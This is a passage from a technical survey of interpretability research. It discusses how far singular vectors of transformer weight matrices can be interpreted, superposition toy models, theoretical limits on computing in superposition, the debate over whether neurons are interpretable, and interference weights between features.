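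As a control, Millidge and Black projected the singular directions of random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This shows that training put some structure into the weights, but the test is easy to pass. Latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, produces themed word lists from the SVD of a table of word counts for each document. A stricter control would rotate the top 50 directions at random among themselves and project the results. If the rotated directions gave equally coherent lists, the themes would be a property of the subspace the directions span rather than of the individual singular directions.

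A token list also captures only part of a direction. When Millidge and Black converted a direction's top tokens back into a vector, that vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

### Deleting a direction

A more direct test is to delete a direction and see whether the predicted words change. Deleting the i-th component replaces W with W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and leaves the others intact. Millidge and Black deleted the "fire" component from the head described above and gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested "fire". The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they deleted other components from the same head, and it rose when they deleted the "ice" component.

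This is better evidence than the lists because it links a direction's theme to a specific change in the output. But deleting one component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to similar processing in many other layers. They had not yet found a way to combine deletions into a reliable edit.

### Selecting directions by their effect on a task

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, started from a task instead of a token list. They took the SVD of every attention product and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, including the bias terms, and gave each component a mask between 0 and 1. They trained only the masks, with a penalty on their sum, to reproduce the full model's predictions. In the MLP and output-value matrices, masking a component replaces its input with the one from an altered prompt that has a different answer, so a mask near zero means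 that the component carries no information needed to tell the two prompts apart.

The main task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The other tasks were to complete a year so that it falls after an earlier one, and to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. In the table, KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones. The last column gives the share of prompts whose answer did not change.

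| Task | Components masked out | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The masked model matches the original fairly well on pronouns but less well on indirect objects, where about a quarter of the answers changed. In the task about years, many answers are valid, so a changed answer may still be correct. Ahmad and colleagues report that the selected components gave a much lower KL divergence than the largest components or random ones. These baselines test the selection of components within the SVD. Training the same masks on a randomly rotated set of directions could test whether the SVD is the right way to divide the matrix.

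Some of the selected components have recognisable roles. In a head that earlier work identified as copying names, one query-key component scored names at +3.5 on average and action words at −4.4. Another picked out names wherever they appeared, and the largest responded mainly to the first token of any text.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, ICML 2026) focuses on MLP matrices. Xue and Andrzejak call each singular component a detector–effector unit, in which one direction detects a pattern in the input and the other determines what the unit writes. They measure each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 family, this identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network. The speed is useful, but it isn't evidence that singular components are better units of explanation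 than the ones those networks learn.

### Coherent tokens without a matching role

A direction can have a clear theme and still play no part in the decision that the theme suggests. In Ahmad and colleagues' pronoun task, the largest output-value component of one last-layer head had a singular value of 22.07, and its top tokens were "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". But its average activation was nearly the same whether the right answer was "he" (0.755) or "she" (0.774), and its mask was almost zero.

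Multiplying the difference in activation by the singular value gives 0.42. A component in the previous layer, with a singular value of only 9.15, had average activations of −0.273 and 0.652, so the same calculation gives 8.5, about twenty times as large. The last-layer component may still matter, since it pushes every prompt towards feminine words by about the same amount. The masking method cannot detect a constant push, because the altered prompt produces the same push.

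Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the activations of the gender components with their averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". When they multiplied the change by five, every prediction flipped in both directions. However, they added the change just before the unembedding, where a large enough multiple of any vector that favours one pronoun would flip the answer. The unamplified results are therefore the informative ones, and they support a causal role for these components much more clearly in changing "he" to "she" than in the reverse.

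Vocabulary projection is also less reliable in early layers, because later layers transform whatever an early layer writes. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured this in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They split each matrix into blocks of columns, took the SVD of each block, and added each write direction to the residual stream. They then compared the resulting changes in token scores with those predicted by vocabulary projection. For the MLP down matrix, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was about −0.03 to 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. A reader may therefore learn almost nothing about the model's output from themed lists in early layers.

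One way to avoid this problem is to include the later layers in the matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) converts the whole network into a linear map that reproduces the output embedding for a given input. It then decodes the map's singular directions into tokens. The method works on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, but each input needs its own map.

Manvi and Tajreen also compared their block-by-block directions with those from an ordinary SVD, but the result is not good evidence against the ordinary SVD. They measured the average share of a layer's output energy along each direction, minus the share along a random one. For the MLP down matrix in layer 12, this was 0.122 for the block directions and 0.015 for the ordinary ones. The default settings give 36 directions, and 36 perpendicular directions can average at most 1/36, or 0.028. The block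 directions can exceed that limit only by overlapping, which means the average counts some of the same energy more than once. The ordinary directions, which are perpendicular, together held more than half of the output energy.

### Near-equal singular values

Equal singular values, as in diag(5, 5), leave the directions free to rotate within their plane. Nearly equal values do give a definite answer, but a tiny change in the matrix can alter it completely. The singular directions of diag(5.01, 4.99) are the coordinate axes. Adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries, about 1% of the size of the diagonal ones, turns the directions by

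½ arctan(2 × 0.05 / 0.02) ≈ 39 degrees.

If one axis promoted words for fire and the other promoted words for music, each new direction would promote a mixture of both, even though the matrix's outputs had changed by only about 1%. The same change rotates the singular directions of diag(10, 6) by just 0.7 degrees.

Millidge and Black reply that the singular values of the output-value products are reasonably well spaced, falling roughly exponentially. How much this helps depends on the number of values. If 64 values fall exponentially by a factor of ten overall, each is about 3.6% smaller than the last. If 768 values fall by the same factor, as they might in an MLP matrix, the gap is only 0.3%. The largest few values are often further apart, so their directions are safer to interpret.

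A singular direction may mix several features even if its token list looks coherent. A head's directions often cover different aspects of one broad subject, so a mixture of "writing" and "newspapers" would still look coherent.

An analyst can test whether singular directions are stable by adding a small random matrix to W, recomputing the SVD and finding the absolute cosine between each original direction and its closest match. The noise should be small enough to leave the network's loss unchanged. A direction that changes substantially under such noise could have had a different interpretation in a network that works equally well. After repeating the test with perhaps 20 random matrices, the analyst can individually interpret the directions whose cosines stay high, say above 0.9. Where several directions mix with one another, only the space they span is stable, and the analyst should interpret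 them as a group.

### Perpendicular directions and overlapping features

The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and at most as many as the rank, regardless of how the network arranges its features. In the earlier example with two overlapping rank-one pieces, the perpendicularity requirement put the second read direction about 60 degrees from the true one.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) reply in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that training can make the relevant features perpendicular. They trained a small model to store 20 features in ten dimensions while an attention head learned to respond to one particular pair of them. The head's query-key product had a single large singular value after training, and the two directions paired with that value matched the two features. Those features had also become perpendicular to all the others. The same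 happened with 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for one pair if the features stay fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only slightly.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, most of the attention score should come from a few singular components. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for indirect object identification, one to four components were typically enough to account for the head's preference for a token by the end of training. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values, so low rank alone cannot explain it. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest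 singular values, which truncation would have removed first.

The rotation test is a much better control than a random matrix, but the count of one to four may be too low. Counting stops once the chosen contributions reach the total, and contributions can be negative. If the contributions are 10, −6 and 1, the total is 5. The first contribution already exceeds that, so the count is one even though the second component also matters. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular directions may match a direction common to most activations instead of a specific feature.

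Their theory applies to a head that uses no more features than it has dimensions. When they gave the small model more features than dimensions, some features had to share singular directions, though most directions still matched a feature. An MLP matrix serves a whole layer and probably handles many more features than one head does, so the argument for reading singular directions is stronger for attention heads than for MLPs.

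### Sparse autoencoders and the Geneformer comparison

The SVD directions can be compared with those from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one on the 1,152-dimensional activations of each of the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Of the 82,525 features learned across all layers, only 189 had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the top 50 SVD axes in their layer, and Kendiukhov concludes that the other 99.8% are invisible to SVD.

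This was an SVD of activations, so it does not directly test the singular directions of weight matrices. Using only 50 axes per layer also made a low figure almost inevitable. Even if each of the 900 axes across 18 layers had matched a different feature, 98.9% of the features would have had no match. The threshold also excludes some features that the axes capture. A feature made up equally of three axes has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as invisible even though it lies entirely within their span.

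The first layer had 41 matches for its 50 axes, but every layer from the fourth onwards had between 2 and 13. The leading axes of the later layers therefore rarely correspond to single learned features. Features that matched an axis were also less likely to correspond to known biology, with 14.3% annotated in standard databases compared with 52.5% of the rest. This fits the earlier observation that the largest direction often captures something common and uninformative.

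### Bilinear layers

In an ordinary MLP layer, the nonlinear function between the up and down matrices prevents an exact interpretation of either matrix alone. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoid this with bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input, entry by entry, and apply no other nonlinearity. The output along any chosen direction is then xᵀQx for some symmetric matrix Q, which the weights determine. If Q has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output is exactly

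λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For example, a unit that multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Its two eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the inputs.

Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network with 300 dimensions to recognise handwritten digits. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and many of the leading eigenvectors looked like digits or parts of digits. When they retrained the network from different random starting weights, the top five or so eigenvectors for each digit reappeared with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This is strong evidence that these directions reflect the task rather than the accidents of one training run. The eigenvectors formed clear images only when training included weight decay and added noise.

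The MLP layers in most current language models have an extra nonlinear function, so the method does not apply to them directly. Pearce and colleagues found that fine-tuning can convert a model such as TinyLlama-1.1B to bilinear layers. But in a deep network, the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the method does not cover attention.

An exact decomposition can also contain directions with more than one meaning. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, as singular directions are, and squaring the dot product removes its sign. For example, one leading eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to 1s that slant either way.

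## Why the number of features can exceed the rank

A trained network can fit more than r mechanisms into a matrix of rank r, where a mechanism is a single connection such as "detect this feature and write that one". The clearest example is the toy model mentioned at the start, in which Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, and which is small enough to check by hand. A matrix of rank r has only r singular components, so someone who reads them one at a time will describe at most r mechanisms.

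### The pentagon

The input x is a list of five feature values, each between 0 and 1. A 2 by 5 matrix W compresses it to two numbers, and the network then tries to recover the input as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a bias and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. When each feature is active on about 5% of inputs, training places the five columns at the corners of a regular pentagon. If the columns have length one, the rows of W are

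(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309) and (0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588, −0.951).

These rows are perpendicular and both have squared length 2.5, so both singular values are √2.5, or 1.58. The exact rank, the stable rank and the entropy-based effective rank are all 2.

Because the singular values are equal, the SVD does not single out any direction. In one valid choice, the first component reads the five features with weights 0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51 and 0.20. In every valid choice, each component mixes at least four features. One write direction can point exactly along feature 1, but the other must then be perpendicular to it and cannot match any feature, because no two corners of the pentagon are at right angles.

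The network must copy each of the five features to its own output, which takes five mechanisms. Ideally, WᵀW would be the 5 by 5 identity matrix. For the pentagon, WᵀW has rank 2, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.309 for neighbouring corners and −0.809 for corners further apart. The off-diagonal entries are interference, because they produce positive or negative values for the other features when only one is active.

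### Why least squares misses the five mechanisms

Each row of the product has a squared error of 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 1.5 relative to the identity, so the total is 7.5. The best rank-2 approximation of the identity has an error of 3, because the identity has five singular values of 1 and truncation discards three. One such approximation keeps two features and drops the others, and by this measure it is much better than the pentagon.

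Multiplying the pentagon's product by 0.4 reduces its error to 3 as well, because its two nonzero singular values fall from 2.5 to 1. The scaled pentagon then has the same rank, singular values and squared error as the matrix diag(1, 1, 0, 0, 0), but it stores five features instead of two.

The difference appears only after the ReLU. Suppose feature 1 has value 1 and the others are zero. The pentagon's outputs before the bias are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 changes them to 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118 and 0, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the output for feature 1 remains. That output is too small, but the network can compensate with longer columns, as the trained pentagons do.

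The table shows what happens when several features have value 1 at once.

| Active features | Outputs with bias −0.309 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the third row, the decoded output omits both active features and includes an absent one. In the last row, the five directions sum to zero, so the compressed vector is the same as for an empty input and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

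These failures matter little if they are rare. Suppose each feature is independently 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, so that two or more features are active on 2.3% of inputs. After rescaling the outputs by 1/0.691, the pentagon has an average squared error of 0.030, compared with 0.143 for a network that stores two features perfectly and guesses the average for the other three. The pentagon loses its advantage once each feature is active about a quarter of the time.

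Without the ReLU, the pentagon would not help. The network would compute a single matrix of rank 2, so its error on uncorrelated features of equal variance could not fall below 3. Elhage and colleagues trained linear versions, which always kept the most important features and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis does.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of the same limit, in which two features share one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A linear readout can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, but a ReLU readout explains about 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time. The regression methods described earlier all fit a linear map, so they have the linear readout's limit and can miss features that the network recovers well.

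### Rank as a limit on shares

Low rank therefore does not imply few mechanisms. In the toy models, the number of stored features changes while the rank stays at 2. When the five features are dense (often active), the network stores only two of them, at right angles, but when they are sparse it stores all five in a pentagon. If one feature then becomes much rarer than the others, the network drops it and stores the remaining four as two pairs of opposite directions.

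The rank does limit how much of a dimension each feature can have to itself. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum includes i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has ½, and each corner of the pentagon has 1/2.5 = 0.4. Shi and colleagues note that the sum over all features cannot exceed the rank of W. The pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 0.4 = 2, but so do two perpendicular features with a dimensionality of 1 each.

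In larger toy models, with 400 possible features and 30 dimensions, the features' shares clustered at particular fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposite pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms. Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be partly specific to their model. The limit on the sum of the shares, however, is a theorem, so it holds for any set of directions.

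They also estimate the number of stored features from the energy of W, since each stored feature has a column of length about one. The energy is 5 for the pentagon and 2 for two perpendicular features. In a real network, however, the columns of a weight matrix correspond to neurons or coordinates rather than features, so its energy does not estimate the number of features.

### Packing many directions into a layer

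In two dimensions, five directions must overlap heavily. High-dimensional spaces have much more room. For M features of unit length in D dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct features, summed over the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, are at least

M(M − D)/D.

The proof uses only the rank. The diagonal entries of WᵀW sum to M, so its eigenvalues do too, and at most D of them are nonzero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared eigenvalues sum to at least M²/D. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW, so subtracting the M diagonal entries, which are all 1, gives the bound. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5. The pentagon reaches it, so it has the least total interference possible for unit vectors.

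When M is much larger than D, the average squared overlap is about 1/D, so the typical overlap in 768 dimensions is about 0.036. Random directions do almost as well as the best arrangement. A probability argument shows that e^(Dε²/4) random directions can have every pairwise overlap below ε. With ε = 0.2, this guarantees about 2,200 directions in 768 dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096, although the rank still cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

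Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If k features of size 1 are active in random directions in D dimensions, the readout of an inactive feature has a typical error of √(k/D). In 768 dimensions, this is 0.16 for 20 active features and 0.51 for 200. A threshold of 0.5 would usually distinguish active from inactive features when 20 are active, but would often fail when 200 are. The number of features a layer can usefully store therefore depends mostly on how many are active at once, and much less on how many exist.

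The width required also depends on the kind of readout. Shi and colleagues compare two results for recovering every combination of k active features out of M. A single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as k² log M. A decoder that searches for a small set of features to explain the activations needs only about k log(M/k). For 20 active features out of a million, with constants ignored, these formulas give about 5,500 dimensions for the linear readout and 220 for the search. A neural network layer typically applies a linear readout followed by a simple nonlinearity, for which there is no equally general formula.

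### Computing with features in superposition

The pentagon only stores features and reads them back. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and this requires more weights.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The obvious method uses a separate neuron for each pair, with output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so a thousand features need 499,500 neurons.

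The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair approximates the AND of that pair. For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. Any given pair then shares about 100 neurons. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all the neurons they share output 1, so the average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are active, about ten of those 100 neurons also connect to feature 3, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. The 10,000 neurons can therefore represent all 499,500 pairwise ANDs with small errors. A matrix that reads out all the ANDs has 499,500 rows but a rank of at most 10,000.

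Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer whose input features are in superposition needs a width of about √M/ε² for M features and error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and holding the number of active features, k, fixed. The paper's abstract gives the weaker M^(2/3). Errors would grow from layer to layer in a deep network, so they insert extra layers that correct small errors. The network then needs a width of about M^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed k, a network of width D can therefore emulate a logical circuit of width about D^1.5.

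They also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights can represent all the pairwise ANDs. This complicates the earlier comparison with random matrices, because a matrix with a random spectrum can still make a large number of logical combinations readable. It also means that finding a feature in a layer's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how many features a network can compute in superposition. They consider a fixed architecture that can compute any list of M′ pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, and counting the lists shows that the weights must hold at least on the order of M′ log M′ bits. With a fixed number of bits per weight and a fixed number of n by n matrices, the network therefore needs at least on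 the order of √(M′ log M′) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The limit holds even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half, provided the functions differ enough from one another.

This limit is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' result, in which √M neurons compute about M²/2 ANDs. Computing every possible AND is a single fixed function, so the weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. Selecting particular ANDs and passing them on requires readout weights, which are not included in the layer's width.

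Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. It uses about √M′ log M′ neurons in a constant number of layers and makes no errors when only a few inputs are active. When each feature takes part in only a few ANDs, the construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons. Both inputs write to that set, and a bias of −1 blocks the signal unless both are present. Adler and Shavit report that later work found this technique in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The general construction needs a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of active features. Both papers treat features as on-off values, and neither establishes how many features a real language model computes.

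### What the counting argument implies for rank

In Adler and Shavit's other task, the network must relabel M features in an arbitrary order, so that feature 1 might become feature 57. In terms of features, this operation is an M by M permutation matrix, which has rank M. The network carries it out with a much smaller matrix, whose rank cannot exceed the layer's width.

There are M! possible orders, and specifying one takes about M(log₂ M − 1.44) bits. A 768 by 768 matrix with eight bits per weight has 4.7 million bits, enough for about 283,000 features. If the matrix has rank 64, its two factors contain 98,304 numbers. At the same precision, that is 786,432 bits, enough for about 55,000 features. Reducing the rank by a factor of 12 lowers the ceiling on the number of features by a factor of only about five, and the ceiling is still hundreds of times the rank.

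These ceilings are based only on the number of available bits, and interference would keep any real network well below them. Rank does limit the number of mechanisms, because a lower rank leaves fewer free weights to specify them, but this limit is far too loose to infer that a matrix of rank 64 contains 64 mechanisms.

### Distributed representations without extra features

A feature can involve many neurons without any superposition. If two features are stored on separate neurons, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout recovers both features exactly, and the number of features still equals the number of dimensions.

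Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses an old example about coloured shapes to distinguish superposition from composition. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A code could use one neuron for each object. A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape, so a red square activates two of them. A dense code gives each object its own pattern across four neurons.

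The table of activations for all 16 objects has rank 16 in the first code, 7 in the second (compositional) code and 4 in the third (dense) code. The compositional code has rank 7 because each object activates exactly one colour neuron and one shape neuron, so the two groups have equal sums. Its rank is lower than the first code's because a few reusable features describe all the objects, and a later layer can respond to anything red by reading one neuron. In the dense code, the rank is low because unrelated patterns share neurons, and for most ways of assigning the patterns no linear readout picks out red.

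Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. A set of m on-off neurons can store only m features if the features can combine freely, but up to 2^m patterns if the features never occur together, though recovering them then requires a nonlinear function. Real features probably fall in between, since many combinations of them are rare.

Much of the older evidence for superposition does not distinguish these possibilities. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, traces the modern discussion to findings that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. One study of a small language model, for example, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. Such neurons are called polysemantic, but a rotation can produce them even without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe how random initialisation can also assign several features to one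 neuron, and how training can leave them there even when the layer has a spare neuron for each. Demonstrating superposition requires showing that the layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

### How common superposition is in language models

Part of the evidence for widespread superposition is how performance improves with model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) modified the toy model so that some features are much more common than others, and used weight decay to control how many features the network stored. Strong decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stores only the most common features. With little or negative decay, the network stored nearly all the features, with overlaps between them.

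In the weak case, the error comes from dropped features and depends on how common they are. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−1.2), the loss falls roughly as D^(−0.2), where D is the width, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. In the strong case, the error comes from squared overlaps, which shrink as 1/D, so doubling the width halves the loss across a wide range of feature frequencies.

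Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the 1/D prediction. Some overlap between token vectors is unavoidable in these models because they represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The match with the predicted slope is more informative, but other mechanisms could produce the same slope, and Shi and colleagues think the cause has not yet been established. Token vectors also share directions when their tokens have related meanings, as singular and plural nouns do, so the number of tokens does not give the number of independent features.

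Under strong superposition, the spectrum would be a poor guide to the number of features. The arrangement with the least total interference has D equal singular values, as in the pentagon. A layer that stores only D perpendicular features of equal length also has D equal singular values. Both have full rank, so neither the rank nor the shape of the spectrum could show whether a layer is in superposition.

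Some researchers have argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the superposition hypothesis led people to expect. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons growing by generalising. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

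Cammarata also revisits the image classifier InceptionV1, a source of some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but architectural improvements made 99–100% of them interpretable without changing the model's size or training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, rather than the unrelated concepts one would expect if lack of space forced concepts to share neurons. This is good evidence that superposition didn't make the original model's neurons hard to interpret. The percentages for language models are less certain, since they come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single function and how weak an activation to include.

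*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough for a circuit for subject–verb agreement.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron's output has a single meaning even though its inputs are unrelated. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts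 related to that fact. This is a distributed representation in the sense above, and it does not require more features than neurons.

A neuron's write direction is fixed, so if it served two unrelated features on the output side, it would write a mixture of both whenever it fired. The 1% figure is therefore evidence against superposition among neurons. But it covers only concepts that the researchers' method for decoding output vectors can detect, and that method could miss a weak extra component.

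### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

The residual stream can be in superposition even if each neuron represents only one feature. In the small transformer described earlier, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If every neuron represented a different feature, one layer would write 3,072 features into 768 dimensions, so their directions could not all be orthogonal. Twelve such layers would have 36,864 neurons writing to the same stream. Evidence that each neuron represents one feature is therefore of little use in determining whether the residual stream is in superposition.

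The down matrix is a sum of 3,072 rank-one pieces, each of which maps one neuron's activation to one output direction. If Cammarata is right, analysts should interpret these pieces, and the number of mechanisms would be about four times the maximum rank. The SVD replaces the pieces with at most 768 perpendicular mixtures, and truncating it removes parts of many neurons at once. If neurons hold features in superposition, the number of mechanisms would be higher still, and analysts would need methods that can learn more components than the matrix has dimensions.

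The number of neurons needed for one input does not determine the rank of the whole weight matrix. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. Its main sparsity test, as recounted in a later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), used a model that sends each token through a few chosen blocks of neurons called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%. On any one token, the kept neurons can write to at most 320 dimensions, but other tokens use other neurons, so the whole matrix can still have full rank.

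The reply applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a person would have more neurons to read for each token. This makes it harder to explain a model's output with a short list of neurons, but it does not contradict the finding that most neurons have one function.

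## Finding the useful connections among features that share dimensions

An analyst who has identified the features in two layers still has to work out how those features connect. In superposition, the overlap between features creates connections that serve no purpose, and some of these are larger than the useful ones.

### How overlap creates unwanted connections

Suppose feature j in one layer writes along a direction dⱼ in the residual stream, and feature i in a later layer reads along eᵢ. The virtual weight between them is the dot product eᵢ·dⱼ, or eᵢᵀWdⱼ if a weight matrix W lies between them. With n features on each side, the virtual weights form an n by n matrix. Its rank is at most d, the dimension of the residual stream, because every connection passes through those d dimensions.

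The ideal table can be sparse and still have a much higher rank than the bottleneck allows. Copying 100 features takes only 100 connections, but the table of those connections is the identity matrix, which has rank 100. If the residual stream has 20 dimensions and each copy has strength 1, then by the earlier bound on total interference, the squares of the other 9,900 entries must sum to at least 400, which gives those entries a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. The low rank comes entirely from the bottleneck, which also produces these unwanted entries.

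Chris Olah described this effect as weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. In his note, W is a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each useful connection. The interference between two pieces is the overlap between their input directions multiplied by the overlap between their output directions. Suppose the only useful connection runs from feature A to feature X, with strength 1. If feature B's direction overlaps A's by 0.3, and feature Y's overlaps X's by 0.2, an analyst would also see connections from B to X with strength 0.3, from A to Y with strength 0.2, and from B to Y with strength 0.06, all of which come from the overlaps.

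If 100 useful connections each leak 0.06 onto the same unrelated pair, with random signs, the leaks typically add up to a virtual weight of about 0.6 for that pair. Training cannot remove that weight alone, because any change to W alters many virtual weights at once. Olah also noted that a leak can be helpful, as it would be here if B were also supposed to activate X.

### Two definitions of interference

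*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the problem in a network small enough to measure every connection. The network is the toy model from the previous section, with 20 dimensions and 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The paper treats it as 100 copying circuits that share weights, so the useful virtual weights lie on the diagonal of WᵀW.

They considered two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed virtual weight and the weight an ideal network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone does not raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed one is 0.7, the first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole 0.7 as useful if removing it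 raises the loss.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second copy of the network from a different random seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Comparing two runs is therefore a reasonable way to detect interference when we know which features each weight connects. In a language model, the analyst would first have to match the features between the two runs.

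The copying task is unrealistically easy, because the useful weights are mostly larger than the rest. A second toy network was trained to reproduce ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse 128 by 128 matrix and v is a constant vector of −0.1. A has eight blocks of 16 features, with about 10% of the entries in each block nonzero. This gives about 205 useful connections among 16,384 possible ones, and such a matrix typically has rank around 90. The network had to pass all 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them, as Shi and colleagues point out. Olah and colleagues could not find a version of this network in which both the overlap and the disagreement between seeds remained after training to convergence, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

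They also doubt that weights in superposition add up as the 2023 note assumed. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. Adding one piece for each feature gives a weight of 2 + 2 = 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both, so the shared weight here is more like the maximum of the two than their sum. This doubt matters for any method that writes W as a sum of mechanisms, including the learned parameter components that some researchers hope will separate function from interference.

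### Cheaper scores, and weights that act together

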